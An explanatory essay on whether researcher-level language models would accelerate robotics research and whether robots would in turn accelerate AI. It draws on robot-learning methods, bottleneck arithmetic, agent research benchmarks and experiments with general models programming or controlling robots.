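# Could Scaling Language Models Speed Up Robotics Research, and Would Robots Speed Up AI in Return?

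## The question and the background it needs

A language model is a program trained mainly to predict text, though current ones can also process images and use software tools. Robotics is the building and programming of machines that sense and act in the physical world. Robotics has advanced more slowly than language models, and AI forecasters disagree about whether this will continue. Some expect that a language model able to do a researcher's job would quickly produce capable robots, which would then help build more AI. Others argue that progress in robotics depends on things that thinking cannot supply, such as recordings from real machines, experiments, hardware and factories.

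The dispute is over two questions. The first is whether a researcher-level model, meaning one that can do the computer-based work of a skilled human researcher without help, would speed up robotics. The second is whether better robots would speed up AI. The two questions can have different answers. For example, a robot that folds laundry perfectly would be a major advance in robotics but would do almost nothing to increase the supply of computer chips for AI.

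In *From Digital to Physical*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the first half of the question testable by experiment by asking whether an AI agent given only a written task description can write, train, diagnose and correct the software that moves a robot. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools and acting on the results until a task is done. An embodied agent is a system that senses and acts through a real or simulated body.

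### How a robot learns a task

Engineers used to write most robot behavior by hand, combining equations for the arm, a model of contact and a planner. That works in controlled settings, but *LeRobot* (Cadene, Alibert and colleagues, 2026) points out that it takes much expert effort and works poorly in varied surroundings. Researchers now mostly train the policy, the program or neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. In imitation learning, a person controls the robot remotely (teleoperation) and the network learns to reproduce what the person did. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries the task, receives a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

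*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets AI agents a task in which a robot arm has to push a pin into a hole 4 millimeters across. A policy for this kind of work is simple in outline. The insertion policies in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) receive images from two wrist cameras, the hand's position and speed, the forces on it and the state of the gripper. They output six numbers, which specify a small shift of the hand along three axes and a small turn about each. This cycle repeats up to 300 times per attempt.

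*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a full recipe for training such a policy. One of its tasks, pushing a memory card into its slot on a motherboard, closely resembles the pin task. An operator first steers the arm through good and bad outcomes for about five minutes, collecting some 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, and a small network learns to tell them apart with more than 95% accuracy. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the whole task. Next, the arm practices, earning a reward only if the card ends up in the slot. The algorithm draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations and half from the arm's own experience. When the arm gets stuck, a person takes over with a 3D mouse, often at the start and less as the policy improves.

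After an hour and a half of training, the policy succeeded in 100% of tests and took 4.8 seconds per insertion. A policy trained by imitation on the same amount of human data succeeded in 29% and took 8.3 seconds. A known weakness of imitation is that a small error carries the arm to a position that no demonstration covered, where the next error tends to be larger. Training times have since fallen. On a similar peg task with 20 demonstrations, the method in *SymmGrid* (2026) reached 100% success in 18.5 minutes on average.

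The meaning of "100%" depends on the test. Xiao and colleagues require 50 successes in a row, but they allow the arm eight retries within each attempt, which is reasonable because recovering from a miss is part of the skill. Their success check combines the camera's view of the pin tip, the depth of insertion and the force on the hand. Between attempts, something has to pull the pin out and set up the next trial.

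Each of those attempts occupies a real arm for some seconds. This is a physical step, the part of a research project that must wait for real robots, materials or factories. The wait is short for a single skill, at an hour and a half. A thousand skills would keep one arm busy for about nine weeks, or ten arms for under a week, if somebody had prepared each task beforehand. That preparation is difficult, and the resulting skills are narrow. Cadene and colleagues note that a popular imitation method can learn a task from as few as 50 demonstrations, but needs retraining whenever the experimental conditions change. The hardware can be cheap. Cadene and colleagues list a simple arm at about €225 in parts and a two-armed research platform at about €21,000.

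Simulation avoids much of the waiting. Researchers can train a policy in a simulator and then run it on a real robot, which is called sim-to-real transfer. In *Robotic Object Insertion with a Soft Wrist through Sim-to-Real Privileged Training* (2024), policies trained only on simulated round pegs inserted real round pegs in most trials. With a square peg, which was not used in training, the best policy succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and the median one in 9, and success was generally lower when the peg was tilted. Contact is hard to simulate accurately because real friction varies between trials and between robots. A common remedy is to vary the simulated physics and lighting at random, so that real conditions resemble one of the variations used in training.

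Each of these policies does one job. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements, so one network can do many tasks. Developers usually start from a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it on robot recordings. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, places VLAs on the fourth of six levels of autonomy. At that level, the robot follows a multi-step instruction under moderate variation, and a person must step in when it asks for help. The fifth level requires sustained, unattended operation across a broad domain, and the survey found no evidence of this.

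The usual explanation is that robot data is harder to get. Language models could learn from text that people had already written for other reasons. *Teach and Grow* (2026) stresses that a recording that pairs what a robot sensed with what it did and what happened next does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator. Researchers therefore have to collect data through physical interaction to make robots more general.

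### Two routes from language model to robot

The idea of putting a language model in charge of a robot is several years old. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, introduced SayCan, a system for a mobile robot in a kitchen. Ask a language model for help with a spilled drink and it may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use if the room has none. SayCan therefore restricts the model to a list of skills that the robot has already learned, 551 of them in this case. For each skill it multiplies two probabilities:

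*p(the skill is a useful next step, given the instruction) × p(the skill will succeed, given the present situation)*

The language model provides the first number, and a function trained by reinforcement learning provides the second. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product of the two numbers, and the process repeats. Swapping in a better language model improved the robot's performance, an early hint that scaling language models could speed up robotics research. But the robot could only carry out skills on the list.

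Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) loosened that restriction in *Code as Policies* by having the model write a short program. For example, when told to move a red block 5 centimeters to the right at a time while it is left of a blue bowl, the model writes a loop that checks both positions and calls a motion command until the block is no longer left of the bowl. This took no additional training, but it relied on object detectors and motion commands that other people had already built.

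Both systems belong to the operating route, in which the model improves robotics by controlling robots itself, as a remote human operator would. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) compares the model to a puppeteer working a robot body from the cloud. The approach is appealing because the model could use any robot with an internet connection. Its main drawbacks are unreliability and delay. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the models it tested manage well under one. An arm bolted to a table tolerates delay better.

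In the research route, the language model designs, trains and tests the software or hardware that robots use. The pin-insertion policy would be an example if an AI agent, rather than Luo and colleagues, had chosen the cameras, written the training code and decided what to try next. The language model's speed matters much less here, because the finished policy runs without it.

The line between operating a robot and doing robotics research is a little blurry. Berman and colleagues let models set motor forces directly, write a controller in code, command a pretrained policy, or train a new policy. Setting forces and commanding a policy count as operating, while training a policy counts as research. Writing a controller is operating if the program is used once, but closer to research if it runs for months.

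A model can also get physical work done without capable robots by directing people. Human workers could wire the arm, swap the gripper and carry parts on the model's instructions, though at human speed and for human wages. Xiao and colleagues mention AI research systems that already leave their laboratory tests to humans. A model can also play a smaller role by giving advice. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave employees with no robotics expertise a robot dog to work with in 2025. The team that could consult Claude substantially outperformed the team that could not.

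### The feedback loop

A feedback loop exists if AI improves physical systems and these in turn supply what makes AI improve faster. Drawn as arrows, it looks like this:

- AI → robotics research → better policies and better hardware
- AI → existing robots → more physical work from the same machines
- AI → human workers → physical steps that robots cannot yet do
- Robots in use → recordings → better policies
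- Robots in laboratories → more experiments → faster research
- Robots in factories → more robots
- Robots in factories and on building sites → chips, power plants and data centers → more computing power → better AI

The first three arrows make up the first half of the question. The last arrow, which is the longest, makes up most of the second half. In 2022, Ahn and colleagues raised the possibility of a shorter path from robots back to AI when they asked whether a robot's experience could improve the language model itself.

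Speeding up one step in the loop helps little if the next step has to wait for a factory. Growth models of the loop therefore depend heavily on the robot doubling time, the time a stock of robots and machines would need to produce another stock of the same size. Existing stocks matter too. An overhang is an unused stock, such as computing power or idle robots, that allows fast progress once a missing part arrives. Isola's puppeteer would use such an overhang, because existing robots might need no new sensors, motors or onboard computers.

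### What "alone" could mean

Scaling a language model means training a larger one on more data with more computing power. Whether scaling language models *alone* would be enough for robotics depends on what the word excludes, and people use it in at least three ways:

- No robot data: nothing in the system has learned from robot recordings.
- No special effort: developers build general models that see images and use tools, and do nothing in particular for robotics.
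- No robots: the model has computers to work with, but no robots or laboratories.

Few experiments cleanly test the "no robot data" condition. SayCan doesn't meet it because its skills came from robot training, and neither does any system in which a language model instructs a VLA. The closest test is to have the language model control the robot's joints or hand directly. Even then, as Berman and colleagues acknowledge, classic control problems are common in models' training data.

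"No special effort" is easier to study and is probably what most people have in mind. Berman and colleagues describe the model they studied as a general-purpose chat model with no robotics training.

| Kind of evidence | What it tests |
|---|---|
| General models that program or operate robots | No special effort; direct control also comes near to no robot data |
| AI agents doing robotics research in simulation | No special effort; also no robots, until a policy moves to a real machine |
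| AI agents doing research on real robots | No special effort, with people supplying the robots and the laboratory |
| Robots in use and the data behind them | How much robot data and robot time present systems need, and so how much "alone" would have to replace |
| Growth models | None of the three; they assume that robots and factories grow along with AI |
| Forecasts | Whichever meaning the forecaster has in mind |

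A negative result under one meaning is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model that could not learn to insert a pin without access to a robot might still learn the task in an afternoon with one robot arm.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, yet lack a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. Moravec's paradox is the more general observation that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and the reverse. *Moravec’s paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example that people struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can effortlessly draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but matched people at finding cats only in the 2010s. Moravec's explanation was that natural selection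 had shaped seeing and moving over a very long time, while abstract reasoning is recent and, on this view, not intrinsically difficult.

Arvind Narayanan disputes nearly all of this in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, so the remaining tasks will fit the paradox whether or not it is true. Narayanan also thinks the paradox gives false comfort about robots, because computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until performance improved sharply around 2012.

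That is a good objection to using the paradox as a forecast. Robotics still lags, but the shortage of robot data accounts for much of the lag without any appeal to evolution. This explanation also leaves more room for change, because money and machines can produce more recordings.

The paradox applies mainly to the operating route. Reading papers, writing training code and choosing the next experiment are desk work, which language models do best. A model that is very bad at steering a robot arm could still train a policy that steers it well.

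## The argument that a researcher-level model would speed up robotics

The case for a speed-up has four premises:

1. Language models are reaching the level of a skilled researcher on computer-based work.
2. Much of robotics research is computer-based work.
3. More of this work produces better robots.
4. The physical steps that remain do not cancel the gain.

If all four claims hold, robotics should speed up once such models arrive, even if nobody trains them on robot data. Most critics accept that models are getting better at research and mainly dispute the claim about physical steps.

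### How close models are to doing research

Some of the most direct figures come from the companies that build the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, covers tasks its researchers hand to AI agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents finished an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the rise could come from people learning which tasks to hand over.

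Success also varied a lot by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. Both jobs have close equivalents in robotics, where teams have to monitor a policy as it trains and write code that runs it fast enough on the robot.

OpenAI's researchers were less impressed by the agents' judgment. In The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), interviewees complained about "AI slop" and said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights. The article also reports that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of that company's AI research and development in August, up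 from under 1% in February. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a person, and counts Claude as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, with a person supervising.

None of these numbers measures how much faster the research itself is going. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, a factor of about two is a useful reference point. Almost every experiment in AI research runs on a computer, so the same models would probably speed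 up robotics by less.

A researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from coding, using eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs them. Each attempt may use 40 hours on one H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task serves as the standard.

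The result is given as a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier on that task is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each, about a thirtieth of the $9,123 for the experts. Recent models have improved mainly by reaching good answers sooner. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final results has doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

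Three of the detailed findings matter for robotics:

- **Noise.** The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the models tested, rarely repeated an experiment. Robot experiments are noisy, so this habit would be costly.
- **Missing scores.** On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, and models had to build their own measure of progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Few robotics projects come with a ready-made score.
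- **Originality.** Out of 540 submissions by models, none contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The human experts invented nothing either, so this may reflect the tasks as much as the models.

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, and models look weaker at that. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the recorded preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the original tests, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

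No model can yet do all of a researcher's computer-based work. But on well-defined problems with fast scoring, the best models already choose experiments more efficiently than good human researchers, and progress over the past year has been fast. It seems reasonable to assume that such a model will exist and ask how it would affect robotics.

### How much of robotics research happens at a desk

When Luo and colleagues trained their memory-card policy, for example, the final run needed the arm only for the demonstrations and a short period of practice. The rest was desk work: choosing the cameras, designing the network, deciding how to mix demonstrations with practice, writing the software and working out why attempts failed. Earlier versions of the method presumably needed the arm too, so the final run understates the physical work. But people on a project like this probably spend most of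 their time at a computer.

Much of that work also resembles what agents already do for language-model companies. Robotics teams have to store and search huge amounts of video, feed it to processors quickly, keep training runs from failing and estimate when a model is likely to be wrong. An agent that is good at this kind of work for language models should also be useful in robotics.

Simulators are an especially promising target because their contact physics is inaccurate, and improving a simulator takes mainly programming and knowledge of physics. A model could therefore help a great deal with simulators even if it fell short of a human researcher in other work. Every later project that uses an improved simulator would also benefit.

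Better algorithms can also partly make up for missing data. In image recognition, researchers have repeatedly found training methods that reach the same accuracy with fewer examples. A similar gain in robotics would reduce the hours of recordings needed to train a robot. Finding one might not require original ideas, since VLAs and the better TasteVal submissions came largely from combining existing parts.

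Much less of the research can be done at a desk for hardware than for software. A team developing a new artificial muscle has to make the material, build it into a joint and see when it breaks. How much a researcher-level model would help robotics therefore depends on whether the obstacle is software or hardware.

### An improved robot has to be tested outside the computer

*And then we get the robots*, an article in Inference Magazine, makes the main objection. Accounts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, tend to assume that capable robots will follow soon afterwards. The article argues that fast progress in AI research does not carry over to robotics, because improvements in robotics are harder to check. Researchers can test an improved AI researcher entirely within a computer, but they need expensive feedback from the real world to find out whether an automated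 robotics researcher has designed a better algorithm.

Failure can also do more harm in robotics. A language model can safely attempt a math problem thousands of times, while a car that learns by trial and error can kill someone. Google once tried to make up for the shortage of recordings by running a room full of robot arms around the clock, but later closed the room.

Testing an improvement on a robot can take hours or days. Suppose a new training method raises a robot's success rate from 90% to 95%. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power) takes roughly 430 trials of each version. If each trial takes half a minute, including the time to reset the scene, the comparison takes about seven hours of robot time. If the task is folding a load of laundry and each trial takes five minutes, it takes about three days. Scoring a TasteVal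 submission typically takes under ten minutes, and the result contains little noise.

Simulation weakens this objection, as Inference Magazine accepts. Even an imperfect simulator can save time if it usually ranks better policies above worse ones, because researchers can test a thousand versions virtually and try only the best few on a robot. The magazine doubts that this approach will soon work for fine motor control. Its example of a learned simulator, Google DeepMind's Genie 2 from late 2024, could turn an image into a 3D world that stayed consistent for up to a minute. That is more useful for planning a route through a room than for predicting whether a screw will catch its thread.

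The objection is stronger for hardware. Inference Magazine argues that even with the best possible software, today's robots could not do every physical job, partly because their hands are far weaker and less sensitive than human hands. Electric motors produce little turning force for their weight, react slowly and work badly at small sizes. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, is paying for several alternatives. One group is developing a material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it, as part of an artificial skin. Another is trying to replace the gearbox with an arrangement of magnets. A third is building clutches so that one gearbox can drive several joints.

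A researcher-level model could help design robot hardware by proposing materials or suggesting where to place sensors so that the wiring stays simple. But no current simulation can reliably predict how an artificial skin will hold up after a month of heavy use. Inference Magazine expects very good AI to reduce the rounds of building and testing but not eliminate them, which would leave prototyping and manufacturing as the limit on progress.

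This is a convincing argument against robots arriving within weeks of a researcher-level model, but a weaker one against a large speed-up. A team that needs five prototypes instead of twenty still has to wait for a workshop to build each one, but it finishes much sooner.

### The reply that a model could simply operate the robots

A reader's comment on the essay asks why an advanced AI would need to research robot algorithms at all when it could pilot the robots directly. People can learn to use an unfamiliar teleoperated robot after hours of practice, and the reader expects an AI produced by an intelligence explosion to do at least as well. On this view, robotics becomes no harder than building robots for a skilled remote operator.

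The reader, who claims no expertise in the hardware, adds that teleoperated robots seem more capable and cheaper than most people assume. One example is a video, probably more than ten years old, of a remotely operated robot folding sheets and clearing a table in a messy house. If a person can tidy a house through a robot, its arms and cameras are good enough for that job, and the missing part is a controller.

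People who expect AI to bring very rapid industrial growth have developed this reply further, starting from an AI that can do essentially all remote work. Such work already includes flying drones, operating cranes and performing some surgery. They argue that doing all of it well takes spatial reasoning, physical prediction and the ability to keep learning on the job, and that a system with those abilities could learn to run most machines much as a person does. They don't see tacit knowledge, which skilled workers have trouble putting into words, as a special barrier, because office work is full of it too. Every copy of the AI could also use what any other copy learned about a machine.

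Proponents also argue that for tasks that need quick reflexes, a large model could choose the next action while a smaller, faster network controls the movement, as several robotics companies already do. Most fine hand movements last only a second or two, so a group of robot arms or a simulator could practice them an enormous number of times. Existing factory arms would also become more useful. Programming and installing an industrial arm often costs several times as much as the arm itself, and a capable model could work out much of the process on its own.

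The argument is weakest at the step from remote work to real-time control. If driving an excavator from an office counts as remote work, then by definition an AI that can do *all* remote work can drive an excavator. But a researcher-level model only has to do what a researcher does at a computer. It can take time to think when coding or designing experiments, whereas a robot has to react immediately if a cup slips out of its gripper.

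Speed may be the smaller difficulty. A human operator also reacts too slowly to balance a legged robot, taking about a fifth of a second to respond to what they see. Teleoperation works because the robot's own software handles balance and motor forces while the person decides where to go and what to grasp. A model doing the person's job would need to make a few good decisions a second. The models that Berman and colleagues tested were slower than that, but much closer to it than to the speed needed for balancing.

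Learning to use the controls could be harder. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in hours partly because a lifetime of moving their own bodies has taught them how hard to squeeze a paper cup and what a drawer does when it jams. A model trained mostly on text and images may have read about these things but be unable to apply that knowledge quickly enough. Success at desk work is also weak evidence that a model could control a robot arm, because by OpenAI's figures, its agents' success rate was 79% on one kind of desk work and 25% on another at the same company.

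A researcher-level model would not need to be good at controlling robots from the start, because it could train itself or a smaller network to do the job. If it can operate a robot slowly, with many failures, it can keep the recordings of its successful attempts and train a fast policy on them. This would replace the human operators who now record demonstrations, whose wages are a large part of the cost of robot data, but collecting the data would still take robot time.

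In another comment on the essay, the blogger dynomight argues that however well an AI controlled robots, there would at first be too few of them, and their hardware would not be good enough. People would have to do the physical work of building better robots and the factories to make them. The process would gradually speed up until it could run without people, but power plants and factories take years to build.

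### The older objection that intelligence needs a body

Some researchers have doubted that a system without a body could become intelligent. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist then at MIT, argued in 1991 in *Intelligence without representation* that AI should begin with complete machines that sense and act in the real world. He built robots from layers of simple behaviors, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, and gave them no central model of their surroundings. Like Moravec, Brooks drew on evolution, and he thought reasoning would be fairly simple to add once a machine could move and perceive well.

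The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a related difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would find that every definition leads only to more symbols. Harnad concluded that some symbols have to be connected to things through the senses before any of them can mean something to the system that uses them.

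These arguments have held up poorly as predictions about desk work. Language models with no body write software and design experiments, whether or not they understand the words they use. Models that process images also have some of the sensory connection that Harnad asked for. A narrower version of the objection is more plausible. A system that learns only from records of what others did gets little practice correcting its own mistakes, and few of those records include force or touch. This would make it harder to control a robot, but matters less for writing training code.

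Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who left Meta to found a company in this area, holds a current version of this view. He argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence because text contains too little information about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through sight as the largest language models are trained on. LeCun wants AI to learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next and what an action would change.

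Even if LeCun is right and robots need world models, a researcher-level language model could help to build them. In 2025, he and colleagues at Meta trained a world model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, followed by less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan simple movements, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. Most of the effort in such a project goes into software and training, which a researcher-level model could help with.

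### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

How much the physical steps matter depends on their share of a project. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the general point in 1967 about computers that split a job among several processors: the part of the job that nobody can speed up limits the total gain. Suppose that a share *c* of a robotics project's time is cognitive work, and that a model does this work *s* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

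*1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)*

A robotics project might last 100 days, with 70 days of desk work and 30 days of waiting for robots, parts and tests. If a model does the desk work 50 times faster, that work takes 1.4 days and the whole project takes 31.4 days, which is about 3.2 times faster. Even a model that did the desk work instantly would leave the 30 physical days, so the speed-up can't exceed about 3.3 times. If better simulation halves the physical time and the model still does the desk work 50 times faster, the project takes 16.4 days, a speed-up of about 6.1 times.

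These inputs are illustrative. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. All rows start from a 100-day project.

| Assumptions | Desk days left | Physical days left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% desk work, done 50 times faster | 1.4 | 30 | 3.2 |
| The same, and simulation halves the physical time | 1.4 | 15 | 6.1 |
| 70% desk work, done only 5 times faster | 14 | 30 | 2.3 |
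| 5 times faster, and simulation halves the physical time | 14 | 15 | 3.4 |
| Hardware project: 30% desk work, done 50 times faster | 0.6 | 70 | 1.4 |
| 70% desk work; a model takes over 26% of it and people do the rest | 52 | 30 | 1.2 |

Once desk work is several times faster, shortening the physical steps matters more than speeding up desk work further. A model that makes desk work five times faster, combined with simulation that halves the physical time, speeds up research slightly more than a fiftyfold model without the simulation. The last row uses Anthropic's 26% figure and generously assumes that the work Claude leads takes no human time. Partial automation of that kind would barely change the pace of robotics, even if the people doing the desk work felt a large difference.

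Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies the same reasoning to software. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise a company's total output of code only up to a limit. If researchers used to spend half their time on other work, for example, output can at most double. A larger increase would suggest that people had found ways to substitute code for other work, or that they were producing code of little value. Robotics laboratories might do both, by replacing some robot tests with simulated ones and by running many unnecessary simulations.

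The physical share can also shrink if the model chooses experiments well. TasteVal's multiplier measures this saving, since each attempt has one chip and runs one experiment at a time. If Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 carried over to robot experiments, the 30 physical days would fall to 13, and the project would be about 6.9 times faster with no improvement in simulation. That estimate is probably optimistic, because real tests are noisier than TasteVal's, scores are harder to define, and part of the physical time goes to deliveries and repairs that no choice of experiment can prevent.

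Some evidence suggests that experiments are already the scarcer input in AI research. EconoTimes describes a survey that asked OpenAI researchers a hypothetical question about what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, but only 30% of its computing power. In a robotics laboratory, robot time would be scarce in the same way. If desk work becomes fifty times faster, a laboratory will have far more policies and designs than its robots can test, and each one may wait longer to be tested.

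Buying more robots shortens that queue, and this can be cheap for tabletop experiments that need only the simplest arms. Extra machines help less when a single test is slow. A laboratory can run month-long wear tests on fifty sensor materials at once, but it still has to wait a month for results it can use to design the next fifty.

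## Experiments in which general models program or operate robots

The simplest way to test whether the gains from scaling general models carry over to robots is to connect a general model to a robot and give it a task. Several groups have done this since 2025. Results improved so much during 2026 that a failure from July could be out of date by November.

### Programming a robot dog

In August 2025, Ilie and colleagues randomly divided eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams for Project Fetch, one with Claude and one with only the internet. Each team had a day to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. They first steered the dog with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program they wrote, and finally tried to write software that would make it fetch the ball autonomously.

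The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it finished six. On tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its main advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot dog and reading the sensors. Incorrect claims online led the other team to give up on the easiest way of connecting, and the organizers eventually gave it a hint. The other team wrote a steering program faster, but its operator had to work from occasional still images instead of live video. Neither team's dog fetched the ball by itself.

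The organizers had tested beforehand whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the work alone, and it got stuck trying to connect to the robot dog. Claude Opus 4.7 did much better in phase two, which Ilie and colleagues published in June 2026. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered a prompt and approved commands. The model took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without. It also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

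The model still failed to fetch the ball. It could position the dog behind the ball and knock it toward the start, but it controlled the ball poorly. Fetching requires noticing that the ball has gone off course, working out how the last push caused that, and adjusting the next one. People steering by hand learned to do this with some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models very likely could too, given more time and better supporting software.

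The nineteenfold advantage over the faster team is based on three runs of the model and only two teams, both beginners. An experienced robotics engineer would presumably have connected to the dog much sooner. The experiment also didn't test low-level control, such as writing a policy that moves the legs. It is better evidence about the software work around a robot, which takes up a lot of time in real projects and which a model can now sometimes do in minutes.

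### Controlling joints and hands directly

Berman and colleagues did test low-level control, mostly in simulation. Their overall score, an average across most of their robots and tasks, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, the best of the twelve models. Results depended heavily on how the model controlled the robot:

| How the model controlled the robot | Task | Best result |
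|---|---|---|
| Setting joint forces, writing a controller or training a policy | Standing a collapsed humanoid up | No model succeeded |
| Writing a controller in code | Balancing a robot dog | Nearly two seconds |
| Moving an arm's hand step by step | 40 kitchen tasks | 5.5% of attempts |
| Steering a robot dog through a pretrained walking policy | Eleven navigation tasks | 54 points out of 100 |

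Berman and colleagues considered two seconds long enough to show stable balance. Newer models were also better at keeping the humanoid upright once it was standing.

In the kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, the model received camera images and force readings after each movement, then chose the next small shift and turn of the robot's hand. Some models never completed a task, while Mythos Preview completed 11 of 200 attempts. Newer models usually got further before failing because they were better at reaching and touching the right object.

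Low success rates like these can hide a lot of progress. Suppose a task has five stages: finding the object, reaching it, gripping it, carrying it and putting it down. If a model succeeds at each stage 60% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes the whole task in about 8% of attempts. At 90% per stage, it completes about 59%. A moderate improvement at every stage can therefore look like a sudden jump in the overall success rate.

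Much of the difficulty was in knowing where things were. On a subset of ten kitchen tasks, Berman and colleagues let the models move a cursor over the camera image to read the object and distance at that point, which raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Every model tested on navigation did better when told which way the robot dog was facing, in degrees. Depth maps helped little, and extra reasoning did little for most models.

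Informal runs on a real robot dog showed the same weakness. Every model failed to complete one loop of an office hallway, usually because it misjudged or missed a turn. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small trash can, misjudged it as being off to the left, and steered the dog into it. The dog caught a leg in the can and dragged it for a couple of meters before someone stopped the robot.

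### The speed gap

Balancing a legged robot requires 83 commands a second. The models that Berman and colleagues tested produced 0.2 to 0.4 a second, which is roughly 200 to 400 times too slow. With high reasoning settings, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds to produce a single command.

Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while the model chose its next action. Without the pause, every model would have failed because the robot would have fallen over before the next command arrived. Pausing shows what a model could do if it were fast enough, which is useful because models are getting faster. It also means that slow responses can't explain why the models failed to get the humanoid to stand up.

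The experimenters didn't pause the simulator for the arm, which can safely hold still between commands.

Newer models still have this problem. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes an attempt to have OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly control a walking four-legged robot at 50 commands a second. The attempt lasted about five seconds. According to the article, the model does better with robot arms because it specifies where the gripper should go, and conventional software works out the joint angles and moves the motors.

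Another solution is to have the model write a program that the robot then runs on its own. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports on a two-armed robot running programs that a team had developed with Claude Opus 5.5. The robot attempted eight tasks 30 times each without help from the model, so its 92% success rate didn't depend on the model's speed. This method suits tasks where the programmer can anticipate the possible failures.

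### Supervising a trained policy

A language model can also leave movement to a policy and step in only when needed. Berman and colleagues paired each language model with MolmoAct, a VLA that was competent at the kitchen tasks. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model accepted, edited or replaced it. Every language model did far better this way than when it controlled the arm by itself, but worse than MolmoAct did by itself.

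Unnecessary corrections caused the loss. For example, if a policy would succeed in 90 of 100 attempts on its own, a supervisor could rescue at most 10 attempts but could spoil any of the other 90. Mythos Preview was the best model at moving the arm directly, but it was a worse supervisor than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it too often overrode proposals that would have worked.

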